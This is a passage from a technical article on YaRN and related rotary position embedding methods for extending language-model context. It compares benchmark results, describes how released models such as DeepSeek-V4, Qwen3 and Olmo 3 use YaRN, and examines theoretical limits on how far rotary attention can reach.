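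The losses on short tasks were smaller for Llama 2. The 7B model's MMLU score fell from 43.8 to 42.5 at s = 16 and 41.7 at s = 32. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it fell from 53.1 to 52.3 and 52.1, while HellaSwag rose slightly, from 77.8 to 78.8 and 78.4. The 13B model lost more on MMLU, falling from 55.8 to 52.8 and 51.9. Peng and colleagues point out that the books used for fine-tuning differ from the original training data, so the fine-tuning text may account for some of these changes.

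In the passkey test, both s = 32 models averaged 99.4 percent across lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The s = 16 models averaged 96.3 percent (7B) and 97.5 percent (13B) across lengths up to 64,000. Each length had only ten trials, so one failure lowers the score at that length by ten percentage points.

Training with YaRN took little compute. The 7B model needed 256 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor for s = 16 and another 128 for s = 32. Peng and colleagues list 640 hours for Chen and colleagues' extension of LLaMA to 16,000 tokens, 6,400 for Code Llama and 64,000 for Xiong and colleagues' model. These projects differed in target length and amount of training, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the method. A closer comparison used both YaRN and Position Interpolation to double Llama 2 7B's context to 8,192 tokens. YaRN reached a perplexity of 3.35 after 400 steps, and Position Interpolation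 reached 3.34 after 1,000.

### What perplexity and passkeys cannot show

Peng and colleagues had doubts about perplexity themselves. Their s = 32 models found passkeys more reliably than the s = 16 models despite slightly higher perplexities at the lengths both could handle.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?*, tested the released 128,000-token YaRN model against two other long-context models, Yi-6B-200K and LongLoRA-7B-100K. On books cut into 76,000-token inputs, YaRN scored best at 1.878, followed by LongLoRA at 2.002 and Yi at 2.069. (They averaged −log p without taking the exponential, so these figures are not comparable with those above.) But plain Llama 2, given only the 4,000 tokens before each word, scored 1.935 and beat two of the three. The scoring method helped it somewhat by providing a full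 4,000 tokens of context for almost every prediction, but the result still shows that a model can score well on this test without being able to read a long text.

Perplexity also hides rare errors because it is an average. Suppose a model must copy 10,000 tokens and gives each correct token a probability of 0.99. Its perplexity is 1.0101. If it instead gives one correct token a probability of 0.001, it will almost certainly get that token wrong, but its perplexity rises only to 1.0108. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) turned this into a theorem for most models with rotary embedding. If such a model can copy some infinitely long sequence with near certainty, it must copy other sequences wrongly with a perplexity close to 1, the perfect value. They saw the effect in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with a long string of zeros and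 the same string ending in a one.

Rescaling the rotations can produce the same mismatch. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) applied Position Interpolation to Llama 2 7B on a long arithmetic task. At 8,192 tokens, perplexity fell from over 100 to 4.39, but the paper warns that such a drop doesn't necessarily mean the model can do the reasoning. *Giraffe* (2023) had already found that perplexity rises sharply when a model fails completely, but is less sensitive than a retrieval test to a gradual decline within the range of context lengths where the model still works.

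Perplexity is still useful for comparing closely related models. *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used several methods to extend the same Llama 2 7B model to 32,000 tokens, with the same training data and a standardized recipe. Among the fine-tuned models that kept full attention, those with lower perplexity tended to have better task scores. Dynamic NTK performed best, ahead of YaRN. Hu and colleagues compared models with different training histories, which may explain much of the disagreement. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes another remedy, LongPPL, which averages over only the tokens whose prediction depends on distant text and tracks task performance much better than standard perplexity does.

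Passkey tests have a different weakness. The hidden number looks like nothing else in the filler, so the model only has to find the item that stands out. Hu and colleagues used a harder test with 3,200 lines, each naming a person and that person's cat, and asked for one cat's name. The inputs averaged 76,000 tokens, well within the YaRN model's supported length. The YaRN model answered 6.5 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 38 percent for Yi and 48.5 percent for LongLoRA. The three models differ in more than their position method, so the low score doesn't establish that YaRN's formula is at fault. It does show that a 99.4 percent passkey score doesn't guarantee accurate retrieval from many similar records. The results in a booking agent's context are much closer to the list of cats, with dozens of records in the same format and only one identifier that fits the request.

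## YaRN in released models

Developers of released models use YaRN in two ways. Some slow the rotations, continue training on long texts, and publish a model whose weights fit the new speeds. Others publish the model with its rotations unscaled and offer YaRN as a setting that users can turn on to extend the context zero-shot.

### YaRN built into training

DeepSeek used YaRN to extend the context window of DeepSeek-V3, which it first trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two further training phases of 1,000 steps each, the first on sequences of 32,000 tokens and the second on sequences of 128,000. Each step used 1,920 sequences in the first phase and 480 in the second, so each phase used about 63 billion tokens. Peng and colleagues had used about 1.7 billion to extend Llama 2's context window by a factor of 16. DeepSeek kept their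 thresholds, α = 1 and β = 32, and set the scaling factor s to 40 in both phases, so the rotation speeds did not change between them. A factor of 32 would have been enough to reach 128,000 tokens, so 40 left some margin.

Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has YaRN built in at s = 8 for a length of about 64,000 tokens, according to *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the context-extension stage used 50 billion more training tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for the 32-billion-parameter model. Long-context data made up 34 percent of that text, or about 17 billion tokens for the smaller model, and came from a pool of scientific PDFs with some synthetic additions. The rest was high-quality short text.

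Olmo 3 also applies YaRN to only some of its layers. In the 7B model, these are the 8 layers with full attention. The other 24 use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. However long the text grows, distances in these layers never exceed the window, so they never produce rotary angles that the model didn't see in training.

Mellum 2, a model from JetBrains, also applies YaRN only to its full-attention layers, extending its context from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) compares three recipes on RULER. YaRN on the full-attention layers scored highest, followed by a larger rotary base on all layers. With the rotations unchanged, scores collapsed past 32,000 tokens. The comparison did not include YaRN on every layer, so it can't separate the benefit of YaRN from the benefit of leaving the sliding-window layers unchanged.

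OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also cites YaRN, which the two open-weight models use to support a context of 131,072 tokens. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used it to extend the context of Kimi K2, released in 2025, to 128,000 tokens.

It is hard to tell how much of these models' success is due to YaRN and how much to their training. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) describes three models extended with YaRN in two stages, using 5 billion tokens at a length of 32,000 and 5 billion at 64,000. All three did worse than when they were extended in a single stage with NTK scaling. The paper attributes this to the two-stage models being trained on fewer tokens at the full length. If that is right, a modest difference in the training schedule can matter more than the choice of formula.

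### Llama 3.1's variant

Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024 with a supported length of 131,072 tokens. The model uses a simplified variant of YaRN that blends the original and slowed rotation speeds in the same way, with L = 8,192, s = 8 and α = 1. It differs from YaRN in setting β to 4 instead of 32 and having no attention temperature.

The lower β leaves more pairs untouched. With Llama 3's base of 500,000, pairs 0 to 28 keep their original speeds, pairs 29 to 34 get a blend of the original and slowed speeds, and pairs 35 to 63 slow by the full factor of 8. With β = 32, the blend would begin at pair 19. The slowdown doesn't keep every angle within its old range at 131,072 tokens, because 8 × 8,192 is only 65,536. The model also depends on Meta's long-text training.

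### Newer designs

Several recent models reach a million tokens mainly by changing attention. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then 16,000, 64,000 and finally 1 million. NVIDIA's documentation page *DeepSeek V4* shows that the model still uses YaRN, with a factor of 16 and an original length of 65,536 tokens, which multiply to 1,048,576. These lengths match the last step in training, from 64,000 to 1 million tokens, so DeepSeek probably introduced the scaling there.

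Compression makes this length practical. Some of DeepSeek-V4's layers merge the keys and values of every 4 tokens into one entry, and a small scoring component then selects the entries each query will read (1,024 of them in the larger model). Other layers merge every 128 tokens, which leaves about 8,200 entries at full length. Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, the larger model's key-value cache is 10 percent as large as that of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2. Rotation applies to only 64 of the 512 numbers in each entry. Because each entry serves as both key and value, the values are rotated too, unlike in ordinary rotary attention, so the model has to apply a reverse rotation to the output.

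Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 mix full attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, which process tokens in order and keep a running summary of fixed size. Qwen lists 64 layers for Qwen3.6-27B, of which 48 are Gated DeltaNet and 16 use full attention. Those 16 rotate 64 of the 256 entries in each query and key, so switching on YaRN changes the rotation speeds of 32 pairs of entries in a quarter of the layers. According to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), Kimi K3 has a similar mixture, with 69 layers of Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of full attention, and a context of a million tokens.

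A mixed model may not need rotary embedding at all. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) extended its model once with YaRN and once with DroPE, Gelberg and colleagues' method of removing the rotations during the long-context stage. Both versions did well, but the DroPE version was clearly better at the longest lengths and was the one released. The paper attributes DroPE's success partly to the Gated DeltaNet layers, which carry information about word order without rotation, so the result may not hold for a model with only attention layers.

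Other developers have returned to raising the rotary base. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model first trained at a context length of 4,096 tokens with a base of 10,000. Its developers raised the base to 1 million, trained on about 220 billion tokens at a length of 32,000, and then continued at 128,000 with the same base. In their experiments, this gave stronger retrieval than interpolation alone. They leave YaRN to users who want contexts longer than 128,000 tokens.

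### YaRN as a serving option

Qwen3 is the best-known model to offer YaRN as an option. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says that Alibaba trained it on about 35 trillion tokens in sequences of 4,096, raised the rotary base from 10,000 to 1 million, and then trained it on hundreds of billions of tokens in sequences of 32,768. Three quarters of the text in that stage was between 16,384 and 32,768 tokens long. For longer inputs, Qwen3 uses YaRN and Dual Chunk Attention, which splits the input into chunks and renumbers positions so that no distance exceeds the trained range. Together they are meant to extend the input fourfold, to 131,072 tokens, without further training.

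The newer models have a much longer base context length. NVIDIA lists Qwen3.5-397B at 262,144 tokens, extensible to 1,010,000 with YaRN, and Qwen gives the same two figures for Qwen3.6-27B. The YaRN factor is again 4, which would nominally allow 1,048,576 tokens.

Common serving software implements static YaRN, in which the operator sets the scaling factor s when starting the server and the same value applies to every request, whatever the input's length. Qwen warns that this may hurt performance on shorter texts and advises adding the setting only when long inputs require it. vLLM's deployment guide, *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*, gives the same advice and suggests setting the factor no higher than the inputs need, for example 2 for about 524,000 tokens.

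Researchers tend to follow this advice and use YaRN only for long inputs, which makes published scores harder to interpret. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) evaluated Qwen3 unmodified on most tasks and turned on YaRN only for those beyond 40,960 tokens, the maximum in Qwen3's default configuration. The short-input and long-input scores therefore come from different configurations. A server that keeps YaRN on all the time matches the long-input configuration, and its performance on short inputs may be lower than the published scores.

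### An agent that grows from 5,000 to 200,000 tokens

An agent's session starts short and grows long, so neither setting suits all of it. For example, a session might open with 5,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, grow by 5,000 with each call, and end at 200,000.

The whole session fits within Qwen3.6's 262,144-token context, so the operator should leave YaRN off. On a model with a trained length of 32,768, the session needs a scaling factor of s = 200,000/32,768, or about 6.1, which exceeds the factor of 4 intended for Qwen3. The operator has to fix that value before the first call, so the model processes even the opening 5,000 tokens with its slow pairs at 16 percent of their trained speed and every attention score multiplied by 1.39. The first six calls all fit within the trained length and gain nothing from the scaling.

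Raising s as the session grows would avoid this, but like any dynamic scaling it would leave the cached keys at the wrong angles. With YaRN the keys may also have the wrong length, because the temperature factor on each key is 1 at s = 1 and 1.14 at s = 4. Reprocessing the whole prompt after each change would fix this, but in this example a server that updated s at each of the remaining 34 calls would process about 4 million tokens instead of 170,000 new ones. Switching once requires much less computation. The session runs without YaRN until it nears 32,768 tokens, then moves to a second server with s = 6.1, which reprocesses the whole prompt once.

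It may also be possible to correct the old keys. *Jet-Long* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that keeps the rotations of the nearest 2,048 tokens unchanged and divides the positions of more distant tokens by a whole number that rises with the length of the input. The cache holds keys with their original rotation. When the divisor changes, the software rotates each key by the difference, which works because two successive rotations equal one rotation by the sum of their angles.

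The correction restores the angles exactly, but the keys and values in higher layers still reflect the old setting. Tang and colleagues compared 9,247 test answers during which the divisor changed with answers during which it did not. The answers with a change scored 0.74 points lower on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.83 lower to 0.35 higher. This result is reassuring for a single change within one answer, but an agent's session would include several changes, and the experiment did not involve tool calls.

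### The cost on short inputs

The same paper has some of the most detailed recent measurements of static YaRN on inputs that the model could already handle. Tang and colleagues ran two chat versions of Qwen3 on the 13 tasks of RULER, with 500 examples per task and three separately generated datasets. These are their scores within the trained length:

| Input length | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B with YaRN | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with YaRN |
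|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 81.5 | 72.1 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| 8K | 77.6 | 60.2 | 78.8 | 81.0 |
| 16K | 70.3 | 17.2 | 81.2 | 74.2 |
| 32K | 63.9 | 27.5 | 77.6 | 76.2 |

The small model's score dropped sharply at every length. Part of the drop at 16K and 32K came from empty answers, which made up at least a tenth of the output on at least one dataset. The larger model lost 7 points at 16K, little at 32K, and nothing at 4K or 8K. YaRN raised the larger model's score at 128K from 3 to 57, so some loss is clearly worth accepting when inputs are that long.

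Larger models can also perform worse with YaRN. When Tang and colleagues switched it on for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, the model's score at its trained length of about 256,000 tokens fell from 74.7 to 62.2. Perplexity measurements also showed a decline that RULER scores did not. For the base version of Qwen3-8B with s = 4, perplexity on books rose from 8.64 to 8.93 at 4K and from 9.25 to 11.51 at 32K.

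The loss probably depends on how far the operator extends the context. When Tang and colleagues extended Llama-3-8B from 8,000 tokens towards 128,000, its RULER score at 8K dropped from 91.5 to 63.4. In their work on AdaRoPE, Wang and colleagues extended the same model only to 64,000 and saw a drop of 6.6 points at 8K. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the test set-ups differed and even the unmodified model scored 9 points higher in one than in the other. Tang and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, but they had a good control. Dynamic NTK, which leaves the model unchanged within its trained length, matched the original Qwen3 scores there almost exactly.

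### LongRoPE2

In *LongRoPE2* (2025), Shang, Zhang and colleagues instead searched for better slowdown factors and kept the original rotations for short inputs. They reported that Phi3-mini, a small Microsoft model, lost 7.56 points on MMLU when extended to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, far more than the 1.3 to 3.9 points Peng and colleagues found for Llama 2.

LongRoPE2's diagnosis starts with the boundary between dimension pairs that complete a turn in training and those that do not, which YaRN computes from their wavelengths. LongRoPE2 treats this boundary as an empirical question because, as *Position Encoding in Transformers* explains, few training texts contain real dependencies between distant words, so the slow pairs get less training than their wavelengths suggest. If a pair makes exactly one turn over the trained length, its last quarter turn occurs only between tokens more than three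 quarters of that length apart. These make up about 6 percent of token pairs even in a full-length text. YaRN's rule counts such a dimension pair as trained, but training may have covered part of its range only thinly.

LongRoPE2 therefore uses evolutionary search to find the boundary and the individual slowdown factors together. The program applies each candidate, a boundary and a list of factors, to the model and measures perplexity on text with hidden needles, scoring only the tokens that depend on distant information. It keeps the best candidates, varies them and tests again. To narrow the search, it allows only candidates in which slower pairs beyond the boundary are slowed at least as much as faster ones.

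Training then mixes short texts, which use the original rotations, with long texts, which use the rescaled ones, and minimizes a weighted average of the losses on both. The model learns to work with either set of rotations, so it can keep using the original ones for short inputs. Shang and colleagues reported an effective context of 128,000 tokens for both LLaMA3-8B and Phi3-mini, and found that their method preserved short-text ability better than earlier methods did. *Position Encoding in Transformers* cautions against assuming the same for other models. For an agent, having two sets of rotations brings back a milder form of the caching problem, because the server has to rebuild the stored keys once, when the session outgrows the short setting.

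## Whether rotary embedding itself limits usable length

YaRN keeps the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions within the angles they covered in training, but a model can still fail to find relevant information in a long input. The weights may not have adapted to the new rotation speeds, in which case more training could fix the problem. Alternatively, rotary embedding itself may limit how much of its context a model can use, regardless of the speeds or the amount of training.

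### How slower rotations could harm retrieval

Gelberg and colleagues argue that changing the rotation speeds to extend a model's context without further training always disturbs its attention to distant text.

1. Pairs that never complete a turn in training reach unseen angles on longer inputs. To keep them in range at s times the trained length, a method has to slow them by at least a factor of s.
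2. Attention heads that match a query to a key by content rely mostly on these slow pairs. Heads that look for a fixed position, such as the previous token, rely mostly on fast ones.
3. The slowdown therefore changes the scores in the content-matching heads, and changes them most at long distances, where the angles are largest.

The first step is arithmetic as long as the weights stay fixed. The second is an observation about trained models that Gelberg and colleagues take from earlier work by Barbero and colleagues. Gelberg and colleagues illustrate the third by applying YaRN at s = 2 to two heads of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model. Average attention hardly changed in the head that attends by position, but in the head that matches content, a large share of the attention around a hidden needle moved between tokens.

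The effect should vary a lot in size among the slow pairs. For example, in Llama 2 at s = 2, a query and a key might point the same way before rotation and be 4,000 tokens apart. The slowdown then reduces pair 46's angle from 306 degrees to 153, which changes its contribution to the score from 0.58 of its maximum to −0.89. The slowest pair's angle falls from 26 degrees to 13, and its contribution rises only from 0.90 to 0.97. At a distance of 100 tokens, both contributions change by less than 1 percent.

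The argument is therefore weakest for the slowest pairs. Their contribution hardly depends on distance, so they are the best suited to matching by content and are hardly affected by rescaling. Most of the damage should come from pairs that nearly complete a turn during training.

*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) examines the geometry of queries and keys, which form two tight, separate clusters in a trained attention head. This arrangement allows for "sink" tokens, placeholders that a head can attend to when it has no information to retrieve. The paper links the breakdown on long inputs to damage to this arrangement.

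### Zero-shot YaRN and cropped text

Gelberg and colleagues tested their argument on a model with 494 million parameters and a trained length of 1,024 tokens. On inputs up to twice that length, YaRN and cropping the input to 1,024 tokens both kept perplexity flat, but with either method the model could not retrieve information placed far from the question.

The results for SmolLM, a model with 362 million parameters and a trained length of 2,048 tokens, allow a more exact comparison. The score is the average success rate over all needle positions. A model that found every needle in the last 2,048 tokens and none earlier would score 50 percent at twice the trained length, 25 percent at four times and 12.5 percent at eight times.

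| Method | 2 × trained length | 4 × | 8 × |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from perfect cropping | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| YaRN | 48.3 | 25.6 | 12.2 |
| LongRoPE2 | 44.2 | 26.2 | 16.5 |
| DroPE | 74.9 | 55.0 | 52.2 |

YaRN's scores almost exactly match what cropping would produce. The averages don't show where the successes occurred, but three matches in a row are hard to attribute to chance.

DroPE deletes the rotations from every layer and then briefly trains the model further at its original length. Gelberg and colleagues found that rotary embedding is valuable early in training, because models without it are slow to learn position-based attention. They trained a 494-million-parameter model on about 14 billion tokens with rotations, then on a final 2 billion without them. Its final perplexity was 21.73, compared with 21.72 for a model that kept its rotations and 23.77 for one that never had any.

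They then tested several versions of this model at 2,048 tokens, twice its trained length. Each text contained four needles, each giving a seven-digit number for a named key. The tasks asked for the numbers of several keys, the number of one key, or all the numbers for a single key. The table gives success rates over 500 trials.

| Method | Several keys | One key | All numbers for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
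| Rotary, unscaled | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Position Interpolation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NTK-aware scaling | 21.1 | 19.4 | 16.5 |
| YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| No position embedding at any stage | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

NTK-aware scaling did better than YaRN on all three tasks, which is some evidence for the argument's third step. The model has a base of 1,000,000, very large for texts of 1,024 tokens, so 20 of its 32 pairs never complete a turn in training. YaRN slows all 20 by the full factor of 2. NTK-aware scaling slows the fastest of them by only about 1.3, so that pair passes its trained range after roughly 1,340 tokens. In this model, a few unseen angles apparently did less harm than the full slowdown. Cropping can't fully explain YaRN's 0.5. About half the needles would lie in the part that cropping keeps, so the model should have found some of them unless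 it also fails this task at its trained length.

The comparison with DroPE is uneven. Both models were trained on about the same number of tokens in total, but the DroPE model saw 2 billion of them after its rotations were removed, while the YaRN model had no training after its rotations were slowed. Gelberg and colleagues also tuned DroPE's attention temperature for longer inputs but kept YaRN's standard formula. At s = 2, these temperature settings multiplied DroPE's attention scores by 1.29 and YaRN's by 1.14.

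The imbalance in training is greater for the existing models. SmolLM was trained on at least 30 billion extra tokens for DroPE, and Llama 2 7B on 20 billion, about twelve times as many as Peng and colleagues used to fine-tune the same model with YaRN. Even so, DroPE's advantage for SmolLM across all of LongBench, a collection of long-document tasks, was small (13.8 to 13.1).

These experiments are strong evidence that YaRN can fail when the weights have not adapted to it. They also establish that a model without rotations can handle longer texts than it was trained on, but not that a rotary model would still fail after equal training. Olmo Hybrid's more even comparison also favoured DroPE, though in a model that mixes attention with other kinds of layer.

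### What further training repairs

YaRN keeps the rotation angle of each pair of dimensions within its range from training, but long texts still produce combinations of angles that did not occur in training. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* describes a way to train a model on such combinations without long texts. During fine-tuning, the method assigns the tokens of a short text random positions from a larger range, in ascending order. A text of 8,000 tokens might occupy positions scattered between 1 and 24,000, and the range grows as training goes on. At test time, the model uses ordinary YaRN.

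The main experiment used BABILong, in which facts are scattered through a long passage and the model must answer a question that depends on three of them. The training set had about 4,000 examples of up to 8,000 tokens. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which natively supports 32,000 tokens.

| Version | Average, up to 8K | Average, 16K to 128K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, no YaRN | 23.3 | 20.7 | 18.7 |
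| No fine-tuning, YaRN | 23.9 | 21.2 | 21.3 |
| Fine-tuned without YaRN | 95.1 | 83.6 | 63.0 |
| Fine-tuned with YaRN | 90.5 | 81.3 | 67.2 |
| Randomized YaRN | 91.4 | 90.3 | 83.9 |

Most of the improvement from 21.2 to 81.3 came from learning the task. The untrained model couldn't do it at any length, scoring only about 23 even on short inputs, and fine-tuning without YaRN produced the same kind of increase. The last three rows show the effect of the positions. At 128K, ordinary training with YaRN scored 4 points higher than training without it, and the random positions added another 17.

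Randomized YaRN also improved scores on other tests, by varying amounts. On Multi-Round Coreference Resolution, which asks a model to find the right item among similar ones in a long conversation, the score at 64K to 128K was 68.8 with Randomized YaRN and 44.1 with ordinary YaRN training. On LongBench v2, which asks multiple-choice questions about real documents, the average gain was only 1.5 points for the same model and 4.4 for Olmo 3 7B.

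Training on long texts is the more common remedy, and Li and colleagues ran a controlled test of it in their work on CoPE. They extended three versions of Llama-3-8B, one of them with ordinary rotary embedding, from 8,000 tokens to 64,000. All three versions had the same 20 billion tokens of long-context training, the same billion tokens of chat data and a rotary base of 10 million. For contexts beyond 64,000 tokens, they turned on YaRN at s = 4 without further training.

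The other two versions test the effect of slowing or stopping the rotation of the slow pairs. A pair that doesn't rotate makes the same contribution at every distance, so it can match content without interference from position and can't reach an unseen angle. Hard clipping sets the speeds of some slow pairs to zero. CoPE leaves the 44 fastest pairs unchanged and scales down the speeds of the other 20 along half a cosine wave, from full speed to zero.

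| Input length | Recall: ordinary | Recall: hard clipping | Recall: CoPE | Summaries: ordinary | Summaries: hard clipping | Summaries: CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 29.2 | 25.7 | 29.8 |
| 64K | 97.6 | 94.4 | 97.9 | 11.1 | 6.9 | 30.9 |
| 128K | 71.4 | 82.1 | 76.0 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 27.9 |
| 256K | 26.1 | 36.9 | 34.0 | 9.1 | 8.6 | 32.4 |

With ordinary rotary embedding and long-text training, recall was nearly perfect at 64K, eight times the original trained length. Zero-shot YaRN again lost much of the information beyond the lengths used in that training. But its recall score of 71.4 at 128K is well above the roughly 50 expected from cropping the input to 64K if the targets are spread evenly, so YaRN doesn't always have the same effect as cropping.

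Even after long-text training, the ordinary model's summary scores fell by more than half between 8K and 64K, while CoPE's stayed level. The two models differ only in their 20 slowest pairs, which CoPE clips, so the rotation of those pairs seems to have done real harm. Versions that softly clipped 29 or 34 pairs scored lower than the one that clipped 20, but still higher than the ordinary model.

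Li and colleagues use a theorem from signal processing to explain why CoPE's reduction is gradual. Under the theorem, an abrupt cut-off makes scores oscillate at long distances and creates false matches there. But hard clipping did best on recall at both 128K and 256K, which doesn't support this explanation. CoPE's advantage at those lengths comes mainly from other tasks, including summaries and questions about long documents. On five standard tests with short inputs, the three versions scored within about a point of each other.

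### A lower bound on the base

Good recall at 64K doesn't rule out a limit further on. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, tried to calculate one from the base alone. They compared a key that closely resembles the query with a random key at the same distance m. If the entries of the vectors are independent and share a standard deviation σ, the expected lead of the similar key is

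2σ² · Σ cos(m·θ_d),

where the sum runs over all the pairs. At short distances every cosine is close to 1 and the lead is large. Further out, the cosines of the fast pairs scatter between −1 and 1 and largely cancel. The slow pairs, whose cosines are still near 1, then have to keep the sum positive. Raising the base makes more pairs slow enough to do this. Men and colleagues computed the smallest base that keeps the sum from falling below zero at every distance up to a given length.

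| Context length | Smallest base |
|---|---|
| 1K | 4,300 |
| 2K | 16,000 |
| 4K | 27,000 |
| 32K | 640,000 |
| 128K | 7.8 million |
| 1M | 510 million |

To test the bound, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 32,000-token texts with different bases. Perplexity hardly changed with the base, but accuracy on questions about one sentence among many similar ones dropped sharply at bases below about 640,000, as predicted. The model with a base of 200,000 had the lowest perplexity but very low accuracy. They also trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch on 4,096-token texts with a base of only 100, and it could retrieve information from no more than about the last 500 tokens.

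Men and colleagues also tried the rotary base of 500 that Liu and colleagues had used to avoid rotation angles not seen in training. With that base, Llama 2 kept a low perplexity up to 128,000 tokens, but it couldn't retrieve information from contexts as short as 1,000 tokens.

The bound is too strict to be an exact limit. It implies that Llama 2's original base of 10,000 should support between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, but Xiong and colleagues found that a Llama 2 model with that base could still repeat the first sentence of inputs of 4,000 to 6,000 tokens. Men and colleagues acknowledge that stacked layers can pass information further than a single layer reaches. The calculation also gives all pairs of dimensions equal weight, whereas a head that relies more on the slowly rotating pairs would keep favoring similar tokens over random ones at longer distances.

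### Semantic reversal and positional insensitivity

The right key can lead on average and still lose at some distances. In *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, Du, Harris and colleagues (2026) proved that as the context grows, the probability that rotary attention fails to favour a near position over a much farther one approaches 0.5. The probability that a key which outscores another at one position scores lower at a different one also approaches 0.5. A larger rotary base makes it easier to tell tokens apart but harder to tell positions apart.

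Wu and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with that one, expressed these failures as quantities measurable in a trained model and concentrated on two of them.

A **semantic reversal** occurs when rotation changes which of two keys scores higher for a query. Let Δ(m) be the first key's score minus the second's when both are m tokens from the query, and suppose Δ(0) is positive, so the first key scores higher before any rotation. The order is reversed at every distance where Δ(m) is negative. The reversal probability for a context of M tokens is the fraction of distances from 0 to M − 1 where this happens.

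**Positional insensitivity** concerns what happens when a single key moves by one token. If S(m) is its score at distance m, the response is

g(m) = |S(m + 1) − S(m)| / U,

where U measures the combined strength of all the pairs. (It is the square root of the sum of their squared amplitudes.) The head is insensitive at any distance where g(m) falls below a chosen threshold ζ.

Fast pairs separate neighbouring positions, but over long distances their sum behaves like random noise with an average near zero, which can make the wrong key score higher than the right one. Suppose the slow pairs give the right key a steady lead equal to one standard deviation of this noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the wrong key scores higher at about 16 percent of distances. This rises to 31 percent with a lead of half a standard deviation and 46 percent with a tenth of one.

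A longer context makes the conflict worse, because pairs that were nearly still over 8,000 tokens may turn several times over 128,000 and join the noise. Wu and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which the conflict has no solution. Fix one head, one query and two keys, a tolerated reversal probability δ and a response threshold ζ. Then there is a length M_max beyond which at least one of two things happens:

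- reversals occur at more than a share δ of distances, or
- no one-token move anywhere in the context changes the lead Δ by as much as ζ.

The theorem covers only a chosen set of context lengths, and a normal curve must predict the reversal probability to within a fixed error at each one. The calculated minimum for that probability must also be no higher than δ at the shortest length and above δ at the longest. If it never rises above δ, the theorem gives no limit. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a head works well at lengths below M_max.

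The result also concerns only one head in one layer, and a model has hundreds of heads. One head could use slow pairs to find the right record while another uses fast pairs to read the tokens in order, so neither would need to do both. Gelberg and colleagues' distinction between positional and content-matching heads suggests that heads already specialize in this way. Du and colleagues counter that, in their experiments, many heads and layers were not enough to overcome the limits. That may hold at some length, but Li and colleagues' ordinary rotary model had near-perfect recall, which puts the limit for simple retrieval beyond 64,000 tokens in at least one case.

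The formal results also assume that the head rotates every entry of its queries and keys. DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6-27B rotate only a fraction of theirs. The unrotated entries add the same amount to a score at any distance, so they can give the right key a constant advantage. In a fully rotary head, too, the distance at which reversals approach 50 percent can be very long. In Wu and colleagues' version, this happens once even the slowest-rotating pair of entries has turned enough to count as noise, which would take millions of tokens in Llama 3.

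Wu and colleagues see room for improvement within rotary attention. They measured two weaknesses, semantic reversal and positional insensitivity, in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 task settings, using queries and keys saved from ordinary test runs. Reasoning tasks tended to suffer more from semantic reversal, and searches among several keys more from positional insensitivity. The task rankings were similar for the two models, with a correlation of 0.66, although results for three tasks that involve finding a neighbouring item differed greatly between them.

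Wu and colleagues then adjusted the fast pairs in selected heads without any training. For tasks more prone to reversal, they weakened these pairs or stopped their rotation, and for the others they strengthened them. Accuracy rose by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen and 25 on Llama. These gains are inflated because, for each task, they tried several strengths and reported the one that scored highest on the same examples they used for the baseline. Even so, the adjustment helped in only 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen and 32 for Llama. The experiment is reasonable evidence that the balance between fast and slow pairs matters, but estimating the real benefit would require new examples.

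### How training data shapes the use of each pair

The rotary formula doesn't fix how much each pair contributes to attention scores. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* measured these contributions in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They were nearly equal before training and concentrated in the slow pairs afterwards, in much the same pattern for general instructions as for mathematics problems.

The paper's explanation is that training favours pairs whose wavelengths suit the distances that matter in the data. A pair can rank distances unambiguously only up to half its wavelength, because after half a turn the angle starts returning towards its starting point. Slower pairs cover longer distances but separate nearby tokens less sharply. If all relevant information lies within W tokens, the best pair is therefore the fastest one that covers W, which has a wavelength of 2W tokens and a speed of π/W radians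 per token. For a range of 500 tokens in Llama 2, that would be close to pair 35.

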